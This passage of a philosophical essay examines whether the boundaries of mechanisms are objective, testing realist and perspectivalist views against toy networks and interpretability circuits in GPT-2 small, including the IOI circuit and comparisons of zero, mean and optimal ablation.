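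Node $c$ in the toy network corresponds to the bottom bracket. The comparison is imperfect because someone can control the output by setting $c$. For example, when $x = 0$, setting $c$ to 2 produces a "yes". But $c$ never takes the value 2 in an ordinary run, so this experiment breaks the matching condition.

### What betweenness leaves in

Baumgartner and Casini reply that the new proposal no longer distinguishes components from non-components. Something that passes the experiments is relevant, but failing them does not show that it is irrelevant. The criterion therefore gives no grounds for criticising an explanation that includes blood flow, or node $b$. Their objection holds for the experiments but not for the definition behind them. Nothing leads from $b$ to $y$, so $b$ does not lie between the input and the output, as anyone who can read the network's wiring can see.

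A transformer's wiring is much less helpful. Every head and MLP block in GPT-2 small reads from the residual stream and writes to it, so they all lie on some path from input to output. Exceptions appear only if a head counts as a separate node at each position in the text. In the last layer, for example, what a head writes at an early position cannot reach the prediction at the final one. At the level of whole heads and blocks, lying on a path from input to output does not distinguish the 26 heads of the IOI circuit from the other 130 components.

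Betweenness must then mean more than being on a path, and Baumgartner and Casini complain that Craver and colleagues never make clear what else it requires. If being on a path were enough, two of the three experiments would establish betweenness and the matching condition would have no purpose. Perhaps influence must actually travel from the input, through the component, to the output. A component can be on a path even when influence does not travel the whole way. For example, a drug may lower the level of a hormone, and a low enough level may make hair grow, but the drug will not make hair grow if it never lowers the hormone that far.

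If influence must travel through a component, however, the experiments are not sufficient. Baumgartner and Casini construct a system with two routes from input to output, one of which runs through a component $\Phi$. A background condition has three possible settings. The input affects $\Phi$ under one setting, and $\Phi$ affects the output under the other two, so influence never travels the whole route through $\Phi$. Yet an experimenter who runs the three experiments under different settings gets a positive result each time, and the values match. A circuit researcher could make the same mistake by checking that a head responds to the input on one kind of prompt and that it affects the logits on another.

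The standard remedy is to hold the other routes at the values they would have had anyway, change the input, and see whether the output changes. Path patching works similarly. This kind of test is far better than the wiring diagram, but its result is a number. In a network that does arithmetic with real numbers, most routes will probably carry at least a little influence, so researchers have to decide how much is enough. Kaiser's complaint that somebody has to set the threshold for the strength of interactions applies here too.

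Counting the bracket as a component requires an even looser reading of betweenness, on which a component may merely affect how the input influences the output. Baumgartner and Casini think that this is no longer betweenness, because pedalling does not affect the bracket. This reading also wrongly admits gravity, oxygen and a moderate temperature, which all affect how pedalling moves a bicycle. Craver and colleagues could admit only those standing conditions that are parts of the bicycle, but they had stopped defining phenomena in terms of a whole system in order to escape the objection about fat-handed interventions.

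This dilemma is less serious for networks, because the restriction "only nodes of this network" is clear. It excludes gravity, but not $c$ or any component whose steady output the rest of the network relies on.

Baumgartner and Casini prefer their own No De-Coupling theory, which uses the original objection to define components. If nobody can change a phenomenon without changing some of its components, researchers can use that impossibility to identify components. On this theory, components are the members of a minimal set of parts such that every cause of the phenomenon is also a cause of at least one member, however many further causes researchers include. Baumgartner and Casini conclude that both kidneys are components, though possibly in different minimal sets, and that the bracket is not.

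This test does draw a boundary around the mechanism, but scientists can only support that boundary inductively, by trying and failing to change the phenomenon separately from its parts. The test is also awkward to apply to circuits, because it needs a variable for the phenomenon as a whole that overlaps with the activity of the parts. A logit difference doesn't meet this requirement because it is a result of the attention heads' activity.

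Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, has a different worry about betweenness. If a mechanism is only the causal chain between an input and an output, what counts as a mechanism depends on which two ends someone chooses to suit their practical or explanatory interests. Mechanisms and their levels would then be convenient names, and only the most basic causal links would be real. Kistler rejects this conclusion because biologists manipulate and measure whole worms as well as their smallest parts. He suggests building a separate causal model for each candidate component, using interventions and measurements suited to its scale, and then combining the models with information about where and when each thing happens.

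His description of how the chain gets its ends is still accurate for circuits, where researchers choose both the prompts and the metric. A boundary realist can accept this, because choosing the ends does not determine the links between them.

### INUS conditions

Another group of theories defines components in terms of sufficiency. They borrow from J. L. Mackie, who described a cause as an INUS condition, which is an Insufficient but Non-redundant part of an Unnecessary but Sufficient condition. Suppose a burning match, oxygen and dry wood are together enough to start a forest fire. They are not necessary, because lightning could start one too. The match is not enough alone, but the oxygen and wood would not be enough without it. Similarly, a component of a mechanism cannot do the job alone, but it belongs to a set of parts that together can, and that would fail without it. Kaiser likes that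 this treats a component as a member of a team. It also allows that different teams might produce the same phenomenon.

Her main objection is that mere correlates would count as parts of the mechanism. In ordinary runs of the toy network, $a$ is 1 exactly when $b$ is 2, and the output is "yes" exactly when both are true. If sufficiency just means that one thing regularly accompanies another, $b = 2$ is as good a condition for "yes" as $a = 1$. A classifier trained to read the input from $b$ would be right every time. Node $c$ looks redundant, because its value is the same in every run and knowing it adds nothing to knowing $a$. A test based only on observed regularities would therefore treat $b$, which is idle, the same as $a$, which is not, and would exclude $c$ even though the sum depends on its value.

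The results change if the test also includes runs in which someone sets the nodes by hand. Then $a = 1$ and $c = 1$ are together sufficient for "yes", neither is sufficient alone, and the value of $b$ makes no difference. The pair is also unnecessary, since $a = 0$ and $c = 2$ are together sufficient too. So $a$ and $c$ are INUS conditions and $b$ is not. Whether $c$ counts depends on whether the test includes runs in which $c$ is not 1.

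(Kaiser also objects that some of these theories treat phenomena as capacities, which she thinks they are not, and that others apply only to types of mechanism, and so assume that nature sorts biological mechanisms into kinds. This may matter less for circuits, because researchers usually do want to explain a behaviour across a whole class of prompts.)

### Zero ablation, mean ablation and node *c*

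Circuit researchers face the same choice about $c$ when they decide what to replace a component's output with. Suppose $x$ is 0 and 1 equally often, so $a$ averages 0.5 and $c$ averages 1.

| Intervention | Output for $x = 0$ | Output for $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | no ($y = 1$) | yes ($y = 2$) |
| Set $a$ to zero | no ($y = 1$) | no ($y = 1$) |
| Set $a$ to its mean | no ($y = 1.5$) | no ($y = 1.5$) |
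| Set $b$ to any value | no ($y = 1$) | yes ($y = 2$) |
| Set $c$ to zero | no ($y = 0$) | no ($y = 1$) |
| Set $c$ to its mean | no ($y = 1$) | yes ($y = 2$) |

Zero ablation and mean ablation both include node $a$ in the circuit and exclude $b$, but only zero ablation includes $c$. Resampling also excludes $c$, because $c$ is 1 on every run, so replacing its value with one from another run changes nothing.

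Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can do harm. It can delete information about the input that later components need, or it can give those components a misleading value, which Li and Janson call spoofing. That value may make the network treat one input as if it were another, or put the network in a state that it never entered during training. Setting $c$ to zero does harm only by spoofing, because $c$ never carried any information about $x$ to delete.

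To measure deletion as purely as possible, Li and Janson replace a component's output with whichever constant does least harm. If $\mathcal{M}_A(X, k)$ is the network's output for input $X$ with component $A$ held at $k$, $\mathcal{M}(X)$ is its normal output, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a measure of how far the two differ, the constant is

$$k^* = \underset{k}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_A(X, k),\, \mathcal{M}(X)\big).$$

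They prove that no other replacement value chosen independently of the input, whether zero, the mean or a random sample, reduces performance less on average. In the toy network, any constant above 0.5 and up to 1.5 can replace $c$ without changing any output, so $c$ has no importance on this measure. Replacing $a$ with any constant makes the network give the same output for both inputs, so it is wrong half the time.

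Li and Janson then compared the methods on attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. For the median component, substituting the best constant did 11.1% as much harm as zero ablation. The rest of the harm from zero ablation must come from spoofing, since neither constant contains any information about the input. A researcher who uses the effect of zero ablation to measure how much information a head supplies will therefore usually overestimate it by a large factor.

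The choice of method also affects the size of circuits. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried both methods while cutting models down to the parts needed for one task. With zero ablation, the cut-down model had to keep more components to perform well. The paper's explanation is that zeroing an irrelevant component can disturb later ones that do matter, because they all share one stream.

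Mean ablation takes $c$ off the list of components but keeps its value in the sum, because the experimenter now supplies the 1. Actually deleting $c$ would make the network always output "no", unless the missing 1 were added somewhere else. So we can't yet conclude that zero ablation is simply a mistake and that $c$ does not belong. Li and Janson's measure excludes $c$ for a similar reason. It assesses how well the network could do with a constant in place of a component, and by that standard a component that is already constant can't matter.

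A disagreement between two methods about a circuit is not by itself evidence for perspectivalism. A perspectivalist can point out that the network, the inputs and the behaviour are the same in both experiments, and that whether $c$ is inside the boundary depends on the researcher's tool. But the tools identify different things. In this case, mean ablation identifies the nodes that carry the difference between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ to the output, namely $a$. Zero ablation identifies the nodes whose contributions the network needs to get both outputs right, namely $a$ and $c$. Both results are facts about the network and would be the same for any researcher.

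The realist still has something to explain, because the description of the phenomenon, "The network outputs 'yes' for 1 and 'no' for 0", fits both questions. Philosophers divide over $c$ in the same way. Craver and colleagues, who count the bracket as a component, would presumably include $c$, and Baumgartner and Casini would leave it out. A realist could restate the phenomenon as a contrast, as Craver and Kaplan do, and ask why the output is "yes" for 1 *rather than* "no" as it is for 0. That excludes $c$, which is the same in both cases. Or the realist could accept that there are two ways of belonging to a mechanism, one for parts that carry a difference and another for parts that hold steady, each with its own boundary.

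Either answer works for the toy network, where $c$ is constant and each ablation tests exactly what it is meant to test. In GPT-2 small, a head's output can be partly constant and partly dependent on the prompt, and mean ablation measures more than the loss of information. In Li and Janson's comparison, replacing the output with the best constant did only 33.0% as much harm as replacing it with the mean for the median component, so about two-thirds of the measured effect was spoofing. If two methods give different circuits for a real model, the researchers may have asked two good questions, or at least one of the methods may be a poor test of what it was meant to test.

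## The realist view that fixing the behaviour fixes the boundary

In the toy network, a realist can say that zero ablation and mean ablation disagree about node $c$ only because they measure different things. This reply relies on the main argument for boundary realism, which Kaiser sets out as an answer to a line of reasoning that begins with scientists' interests. Scientists choose which phenomenon to explain, and a different choice would give the mechanism a different boundary. It is a short step from there to the conclusion that scientists impose the boundaries themselves. The realist accepts everything except that last step:

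1. Scientists' interests determine which phenomenon they try to explain.
2. Once they have specified the phenomenon sufficiently, it is a fact which entities and activities are relevant to it.
3. A mechanism consists of all and only the entities and activities relevant to its phenomenon.
4. So each sufficiently specified phenomenon has a mechanism whose boundary does not depend on anyone's interests.

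On this view, researchers choose which behaviour to explain, and that behaviour determines the circuit's boundary. Kaiser attributes this position to Stuart Glennan and thinks Craver is committed to it too, partly because Craver holds an ontic conception of explanation.

The argument depends mostly on what "sufficiently" means. If it means "in enough detail to settle what is relevant", the second premise is true by definition and a perspectivalist can accept it. To make a claim about the world, the realist has to describe the phenomenon in terms of what the network does, on which inputs and compared with what, and then show that the boundary follows from that description.

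Kaiser also points out that the influence runs in both directions. What scientists learn about a mechanism can force them to redescribe the phenomenon, which Bechtel and Robert Richardson call reconstituting it. This helps the realist, because if a phenomenon were just whatever interested the researchers, nothing they found inside the system could show that they had described it badly.

### Kaiser's challenge to antirealists

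Kaiser challenges the view, held by Bechtel among others, that scientists impose boundaries on nature. If there is no fact about which entities and activities belong to which mechanism, then there seem to be no mechanisms, and the world contains "loose entities and activities only". Kaiser finds this implausible. An antirealist could avoid this conclusion by treating talk of mechanisms purely as a way of explaining things, but would then claim almost nothing about what exists.

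Kaiser's challenge is less worrying for neural networks than it sounds. Someone who denies that GPT-2 small contains a bounded IOI circuit can still accept that its heads and MLP blocks exist, along with all their effects on one another, so the parts are hardly loose. The antirealist rejects only the further claim that some subset of them is marked off from the rest as the mechanism for IOI. The challenge also assumes that a thing can't exist if its membership is indeterminate. Clouds are a counterexample, since they exist even though there is no fact about exactly which droplets at the edge belong to them.

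### An average, a template or a single prompt

IOI could refer to GPT-2 small's average preference for the right name across many sentences, its preference on sentences of one kind, or its preference on one particular sentence. Researchers usually choose to explain the average, which is the hardest of these to fit into the realist argument because the model produces one set of logits per prompt and the researchers do the averaging.

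An average can also hide failures. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small made mistakes on 463 of the 42,584 prompts in their training data. A circuit could disagree with the model on all of these and still agree with it on almost 99% of the data.

A circuit can also fail on prompts that the model gets right. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which the IOI circuit does worst. They tested it on a million pairs of sentences, using the second sentence of each pair to supply values for everything outside the circuit. They measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, which is zero if the two give every token the same probability. When both sentences mentioned the same place and object, the mean divergence was 0.59 but the maximum was 8.83, more than 15 standard deviations above the mean.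 In one of the worst cases, Alicia and Steven have fun at a hospital and Steven gives somebody a kiss. The model's top answer is "Alicia", but the circuit's is "Steven".

The circuit did especially badly with kisses and necklaces. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the network outside the circuit become active only when the sentence involves something romantic. Their sentences involve only eight gifts, so the circuit may have other weaknesses. If they are right, IOI with ordinary gifts and IOI with romantic ones may have different mechanisms, a distinction nobody would have thought to draw before running the test. They found no such failures in a published circuit for completing a range of years, where the second year must be later than the first. Its maximum divergence was 0.60, and its top answer was acceptable even in the ten worst cases.

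The choice of measure also matters. When the second sentence could mention any place and object, the mean divergence for IOI rose to 5.15, and in the worst case the circuit's top answer was "them" instead of "Tiffany". The metric used by Wang and colleagues compares only the two names, so "them" wouldn't affect it. A realist can fairly reply that choosing one name over another is a different phenomenon from assigning probabilities to the whole vocabulary.

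A circuit can also stop matching the model when researchers test a wider class of prompts. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) covers variants in which the indirect object appears more than once. The full model is less accurate on these, giving the right name the higher probability about 89% of the time on one variant, while the circuit remains almost perfect. A circuit that outperforms the model does not explain the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues, who had used similar sentences to cause errors in the model, admitted that they did not fully understand the mechanisms involved.

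These results suggest dividing IOI into narrower phenomena. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this approach in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They note that researchers never define a task formally, and that in practice the dataset defines it. They built variants of four tasks that kept the relation between question and answer but, for example, changed the number of people or the grammar, or replaced names with single letters. They found a circuit for each variant and tested whether it was about as faithful on another variant as that variant's own circuit. Of 136 pairs across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. For IOI, only 3 of 21 pairs transferred in both directions.

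The realist can count several phenomena where researchers had counted one if the differences between variants are sharp, but sometimes they are gradual. In one task, the model reads a list of objects in boxes and has to name the object in a given box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object has a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Yet the overlap between circuits, measured as the edges two circuits share divided by all the edges in either, declines steadily with the distance between positions, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbours to 0.41 for the first and the eighth. There is therefore no obvious point at which one phenomenon becomes two.

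*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each IOI prompt, so researchers don't have to group the prompts in advance. The method starts with a head that attends to a particular word and splits the head's input into the contributions of earlier components. It removes the most influential contributions one at a time until the head's attention to the word falls below a threshold. The removed contributions become edges of the circuit, and the method repeats the procedure for the heads that made them.

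In GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits fell into two families, depending on the order of the names. The sentence about Mary and John belongs to the family in which the right answer comes first. In Pythia-160M, another small language model, there were more families, and they followed the wording of the sentence. GPT-2 small uses the same name mover head in both of its families, but the head receives markedly different signals. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as something like the second item in a pair. When it comes first, the name mover relies on more general cues about repetition and parallel structure. (A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive.)

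The families support the realist view. The researchers gave both models IOI sentences with the same kinds of variation, but grouping the sentences by each model's computations gave different families. Still, two circuits can look different without working differently. Makou and colleagues found distinct circuits for copying rare and common tokens, but most of the differences did not matter. Circuits found on one frequency range worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of a circuit's performance. The different signals that reach the name mover are therefore better evidence of two mechanisms than a difference in edges alone would be.

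Glennan would probably welcome the move to single prompts. In his 2017 book, he argues that the world consists of particulars, and that whether one event produces another cannot depend on what happens at other times and places. On this view, what produced "Mary" on one run is a fact about that run. Craver, in a review also titled *The New Mechanical Philosophy*, objects that claims about what would have happened otherwise depend on a comparison, and that nothing in the actual world determines which comparison is right. He also thinks Glennan needs a rule for deciding which features of what happened are relevant.

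In a single run of GPT-2 small, every head that adds anything to the residual stream helps to produce the logits. To find out which heads mattered for "Mary", researchers have to compare that run with one in which they change something, such as a name or a head's contribution. Franco and colleagues need no second prompt, but they must choose a threshold for attention, which they set with a rule of thumb.

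A realist can include the comparison in the phenomenon, as Craver and Kaplan do. The phenomenon then consists of an input or class of inputs, a measure of the output, and a contrast. All three concern what the network does or would do, so the realist is entitled to require them. The drawback is that "the IOI circuit" no longer refers to one mechanism and may refer to a great many.

### Six heads and a target

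Suppose researchers have specified a phenomenon in all these respects, and exactly six attention heads contribute to it. Suppose also, for simplicity, that their contributions are additive.

| Head | Share of the effect | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% |
| B | 25% | 65% |
| C | 15% | 80% |
| D | 10% | 90% |
| E | 5% | 95% |
| F | 5% | 100% |

According to Rai and colleagues, researchers generally take the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target level of faithfulness, usually at least 80%. If we apply the same rule to heads, a target of 80% gives a circuit of A, B and C, while a target of 90% adds D. Each head's share is a fact about the network, but whether D belongs to the circuit depends on the target, which isn't part of the description of the phenomenon. Real heads are less orderly than those in this example, because backup heads make one head's share depend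 on which others are working, and negative name movers have negative shares.

The realist could include every head with a non-zero share. This rule needs no target and gives a definite answer, which is all six heads. In a transformer, however, the rule would include far too much, because few components are likely to have exactly no influence on the output. The mechanism for IOI would then be most of GPT-2 small, and published circuits would be simplified descriptions of it. A realist can accept this, but the boundary would be of little use to anyone looking for a small part of the network responsible for the behaviour.

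Realists can also accept that the boundary is vague. Head A clearly belongs, a head with a share of 0.001% clearly doesn't, and D is a borderline case. How many heads are borderline depends on how the shares are distributed. If they were 40%, 35%, 23%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%, every target above 75% and up to 98% would give the same three heads. Researchers with quite different standards would then agree, because the fourth head's share is much smaller than the third's. With the shares in the table, by contrast, raising the target from 80% to 96% adds all three remaining heads. Researchers can therefore investigate whether a real circuit has a fairly sharp boundary.

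Vague boundaries are compatible with realism, because the size of A's share and the existence of the gap don't depend on anyone's interests. But a realist who accepts vague boundaries has to give up the "well-delineated" ones that Kaiser describes. The challenge about loose entities then fails, because it assumed that indeterminate membership would leave no mechanism at all.

The realist could instead make the target part of the phenomenon. One researcher is then explaining 80% of the effect and another 90%, and each circuit has the right boundary for its own phenomenon. Even then, the boundary is not always unique. A target of 95% requires five heads, and either E or F could be the fifth because they contribute equally. A more serious problem is that the network always produces the whole effect. The class of prompts and the contrast describe the network's behaviour, whereas the target describes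 how incomplete an explanation the researcher will accept. If the phenomenon can include the target, it can include anything else that affects the boundary, and the second premise becomes true by definition. Of the three replies, accepting vagueness seems the best, since it neither makes the circuit enormous nor counts the researcher's standards as part of the network's behaviour.

### Does every question have its own boundary?

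The realist argument also doesn't limit which phenomena people can specify, so it may give real boundaries to far too many things. Rai and colleagues showed the problem by finding separate circuits in Llama-3.1-8B for two unrelated tasks, adding numbers and naming the object in a box. Neither circuit worked on the other task. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, worse than ablating every component, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition.

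They then mixed the two datasets half and half and ran the same search. It returned a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, compared with 0.92 and 0.60 for the separate circuits on their own tasks. But the new circuit was mostly the two old ones put together. Of its edges, 28% were in both old circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit.

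"Adding numbers or naming objects in boxes" is as specific as any other phenomenon in this literature. It has a class of inputs, a measure and a contrast. If that is all a phenomenon needs, the combined circuit marks out a mechanism whose boundary is as real as any other. Glennan's theory of kinds would not rule this out, because it counts things as the same kind if the same model can represent them. Craver objects that any two things that are similar in any way would then form a kind.

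A realist who wants to exclude the combined circuit has to say what makes some phenomena better than others. Rai and colleagues want circuits "whose boundaries come from the model's own computation", and they propose sorting the prompts before looking for a circuit. Their method estimates how much each edge matters for each prompt, groups prompts with similar patterns, and then finds a circuit for each group. When they mixed prompts from different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. There were also seven pairs of variants in which neither variant's circuit had worked on the other, and the method largely separated the variants in all seven.

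The method did less well with subtler differences. For pairs that had transferred in one or both directions, its groups were not consistently more structured than random ones. Within a single task, the researchers also had to set the number of groups themselves, because the automatic criterion produced too many. So a network's computations can show that a behaviour was really two behaviours, at least when the difference is large, but researchers still have to decide how finely to divide the prompts when it is small.

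This allows the realist to say that a precise question can be a bad one. If every question automatically had its own mechanism, as a trivial version of the view holds, no result could show that addition and boxes should be kept apart. A mild perspectivalist, who thinks that boundaries depend only partly on the explainer, can also accept a result showing that they should. Both can agree that the question depends on the explainer's interests and that the network determines the answer once every choice has been made.

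Realists and perspectivalists differ over which choices are part of the question. Two researchers might agree on the prompts, the measure and the contrast, but disagree about whether head D is in the circuit because one wants to account for 80% of the effect and the other 90%. A strict realist would say that at least one of them has drawn the boundary in the wrong place, while a perspectivalist would say that both may be right, given what each wants from an explanation. A realist who accepts vagueness would call D a borderline case, and it is hard to see what further finding about the network would settle whether "borderline" or "dependent on purpose" is the better description. Whatever they think about D, both researchers have to include head A, because without it the other five heads together account for only 60% of the effect.

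## Perspectivalist views and how much each makes depend on the explainer

Some perspectivalists think that much more depends on the explainer than whether a borderline head belongs to a circuit. Philosophers of mechanism who build on Daniel Dennett's work distinguish three grades of perspectivalism. Phenomenon perspectivalism says that the explainer selects the behaviour to explain. Pattern perspectivalism adds that the explainer selects which of several objective regularities to explain it with. Hierarchy perspectivalism says that even the division of a system into wholes, parts, and parts of parts depends on the explainer. Almost everyone accepts phenomenon perspectivalism, and hierarchy perspectivalism conflicts most with realism.

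### Choosing the phenomenon

The IOI circuit is a simple example of phenomenon perspectivalism. Researchers who ask why GPT-2 small picks the right name can leave out heads that they would need if they asked why it picks whichever name it does, right or wrong. Realists accept this, since they claim only that the boundary is a fact once someone has chosen which behaviour to explain.

Craver's 2013 view of functions, which develops a 1975 proposal by Robert Cummins, sounds more radical. A heart pumps blood, makes a noise and gives off heat. According to Cummins, pumping is its function only relative to an analysis of how the circulatory system carries food and oxygen. A causal-role function, in this sense, is what a part contributes to a capacity that someone has chosen to explain. Craver concludes that nature contains causes but no functions of its own, so whoever assigns a function does so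 from a perspective. Garson (2013) points out in *The Functional Sense of Mechanism* that this puts almost no limit on what there can be a mechanism for. In the disease myasthenia gravis, the immune system disrupts receptors in the muscles and causes paralysis. On Craver's view, researchers who want to explain the paralysis may describe a mechanism for it and say that these receptors have the function of producing it.

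But the view makes less depend on the explainer than it seems to. As Gualtiero Piccinini has pointed out, once someone has chosen the capacity, what each part contributes to it is an objective matter. The negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small make it harder for the model to pick the right name, but they may also limit its loss when it is wrong. A researcher chooses which of these effects to ask about, but that choice doesn't determine whether either effect exists.

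According to Richard Boyd, the members of a natural kind, such as a disease or a species, share a cluster of properties because some mechanism keeps the properties together. Criticizing this theory in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, Craver (2009) argues that people have to decide, partly by convention, which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins.

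Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, explain why the first two decisions are hard. People can acquire HIV in different ways and end up with the same symptoms, so classifying cases by origin gives different groups from classifying them by what is happening in the body now. Two mechanisms can also match in outline but differ in detail. For example, the circuits in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M could both count as finding the repeated name and avoiding it, in which case they have the same type of mechanism. If the exact signals between heads matter, their mechanisms are probably of different types.

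A realist can leave all this sorting to convention, because whether two circuits are of one type is a separate question from where either of them ends. Biologists can likewise disagree about whether two animals belong to one species while agreeing on where each animal's body ends. Craver's remaining point is about boundaries. According to Onishi and Serpico, he holds that without purposes or goals there is no principle for dividing an organism into working parts. The realist can agree, and reply that a purpose is needed only to choose the phenomenon.

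### Choosing which pattern to track

Someone can explain a thermostat by the rates at which its two metals expand, by how its coil, lever and switch move one another, or by what it is for. Each explanation relies on a different regularity. Dennett calls such regularities real patterns. For him, a set of data contains a real pattern if it can be compressed, meaning that some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item.

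Suppose researchers record whether a certain head attends most to the right name on each of 1,000 prompts, and it does so on 950. Listing the results takes 1,000 bits. Alternatively, the researchers can state the rule that the head attends most to the right name, and then say which prompts are exceptions. With $n$ prompts and $k$ exceptions, this description has a length of

$$L(\text{rule}) + \log_2 \binom{n}{k} \ \text{bits},$$

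where $L(\text{rule})$ is the number of bits needed to state the rule and the number of exceptions. The 50 exceptions take about 282 bits, so there is a real pattern as long as the rule takes fewer than 718. That would be true even if nobody had looked.

Now suppose that a more complicated rule that accounts for the order of the names has only 20 exceptions, which take about 138 bits to specify. If this rule takes 144 bits more to state than the simple one, the two descriptions are equally long. Both patterns are real, and an explainer who wants a simple rule will choose a different pattern from an explainer who wants few exceptions.

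The realist can reply that exact ties are rare and that the shortest description is the right one. But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Switching between general-purpose programming languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for a huge dataset. For a small object like a circuit, that number may be larger than the difference in length between the rival descriptions. So compression shows that a pattern exists, but does not always show which of two patterns is better.

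Explainers can also choose only among patterns that their tools detect. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) compares two ways of recognising specialised heads while a model is still training. One scores how strongly a head attends to a particular kind of target, and counts the head as specialised if it scores above 30. The other ablates the heads and measures the damage. Early in the training of Pythia 1B, the heads that attend to the previous token had a score of 74, yet ablating them left accuracy unchanged and slightly improved the model's loss. At an early stage of OLMo 1B's training, the heads that would come to attend to the first token scored only 0.6, yet ablating them reduced accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than ablating comparable heads did. Researchers who wanted to know which heads each model was relying on would have picked the wrong ones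 in both models if they had looked only at attention.

A realist can easily explain this by distinguishing where a head attends from whether the model's predictions depend on that head. For the realist, only that dependence makes the head a working part, so researchers who drew a circuit from attention scores alone would be making a mistake rather than adopting a perspective.

Realism is harder to defend when both patterns matter to the output. The name mover head that Franco and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small receives different signals for the two orders of the names, and for one order four earlier heads jointly produce the signal. Researchers can divide this process into heads, which makes the name mover a single part that belongs to two circuits, or into signals, which makes one part spread over four heads. Both divisions describe influences on the output.

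William Wimsatt described such cases in the 1970s. According to Kaiser, he called a system interactionally complex when different theoretical perspectives divide it into parts whose boundaries do not coincide. Wimsatt still considers himself a realist about a "messy world", in which order is usually local. A realist can say much the same about GPT-2 small, because divisions with different boundaries can both be real, as a continent's climate zones and language areas are.

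On this reply, both boundaries can be real, but specifying the phenomenon doesn't determine a unique boundary unless researchers also specify what kind of part to look for. They can fix the prompts, the measure and the contrast and still have a choice between heads and signals.

### Who decides what is a part of what?

Biologists usually describe mechanisms as nested. The circulatory system contains a heart, the heart contains muscle, and muscle contains cells. Lena Kästner argued in 2018 that such levels reflect the epistemic perspectives of different researchers, and called this kind of perspectivalism "metaphysically neutral", so that a full-blown realist could accept it. Dewhurst and Isaac, in *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism*, argue that it is not neutral at all. They mainly discuss Craver, who holds both that functions are perspectival and that mechanisms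 really have levels. Their argument against the combination runs as follows:

1. People assign functions from a perspective.
2. Assigning a function to a part determines which of its interactions count. A neuron takes in sugar, gives off heat and passes on signals. If its function is to pass on signals, only the signals count as its inputs and outputs.
3. The interactions that count determine the levels. Here Dewhurst and Isaac rely on a principle that Craver and Bechtel defended in 2007, which says that causes act only between things on the same level. Things that interact are therefore on one level, and their components are on the level below.
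4. So levels are perspectival too.

Dewhurst and Isaac argue that only a function makes one way of dividing a thing into parts more relevant than another. One could object that the parts can be found first and assigned functions later, since someone who has no idea what a grandfather clock is for can still see its gears, weights and cabinet. They reply that the same person could also divide the clock into left and right halves, or into metal and wood. The clock's relevant parts are different when it is used as a doorstop than when it is used to tell time.

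It still doesn't follow that levels are unreal, because the hierarchies that different people describe might all fit together into one. Dewhurst and Isaac therefore state exactly what realism about levels requires. The family $F_x$ of an entity $x$ contains everything connected to $x$ by a chain of part–whole relations, upwards or downwards. Its peer group $[x]$ contains everything connected to $x$ by a chain of interactions in either direction, including $x$ itself. The condition is that nothing belongs to both:

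$$\forall x\,\big(F_x \cap [x] = \varnothing\big).$$

In other words, nothing interacts with its own parts or with a whole that it belongs to, even through intermediaries.

Their counterexample comes from neuroscience. Neuron $p$ sends a chemical signal to neuron $q$ across a synapse, so $p$ and $q$ are on the same level. Neurons can also affect one another by ephaptic coupling, in which a group of neurons produces an electromagnetic field that changes the firing of another neuron. Chiang and colleagues (2019) observed slow waves of activity spreading through brain tissue that they had cut to rule out transmission by synapses. If $q$ belongs to a group that produces a field $f$, and $f$ affects $p$, then someone explaining ephaptic coupling would put $f$ and $p$ on one level because they interact, and $q$ a level below because it is a component of $f$. Each hierarchy satisfies the condition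 on its own, but the two together violate it, because $q$ is then both in the family of $f$, as one of its components, and in the peer group of $f$, since $f$ interacts with $p$ and $p$ interacts with $q$.

GPT-2 small allows a similar construction. In a circuit diagram, an earlier head sends something directly to a later head, which puts the two on the same level. But the later head reads the residual stream, which is the sum of many components' contributions. GPT-2 small also rescales this sum before the head reads it, by an amount that depends on the whole vector, so the later head never receives one contribution by itself. Someone who treats the stream as a single thing will say that the stream interacts with the later head, and that the earlier head's contribution is a component of the stream, one level down. The contribution is then in both the stream's family and its peer group. The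 choice affects what researchers can leave out, because they can include one contribution without the others in a circuit made of heads, but not in a circuit that has the whole stream as a part.

The realist should question the principle about levels. If the synapse, the field and their effects all exist, the condition fails regardless of what anyone wants to explain. That is a reason to think that causes are not confined to levels, but it doesn't show that the neurons' interactions depend on a perspective. Dewhurst and Isaac accept much of this. On their view, people who think functions are perspectival can still be realists about entities and activities, about which things are parts of which, and which things interact. They only have to give up the claim that parthood and interaction constrain each other in the way the condition describes.

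This is enough for much of what circuit researchers want. The effect of ablating a head on the logits does not depend on whether the head is on the same level as the residual stream. A researcher who defines a circuit's boundary by such effects doesn't need levels, but one who defines it by membership in one correct hierarchy has a serious problem. The two authors disagree about what to do next. One accepts perspectivalism and looks for less demanding structure to be a realist about, and the other wants to find functions that don't depend on anyone's interests.

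### Boundaries without a natural scale

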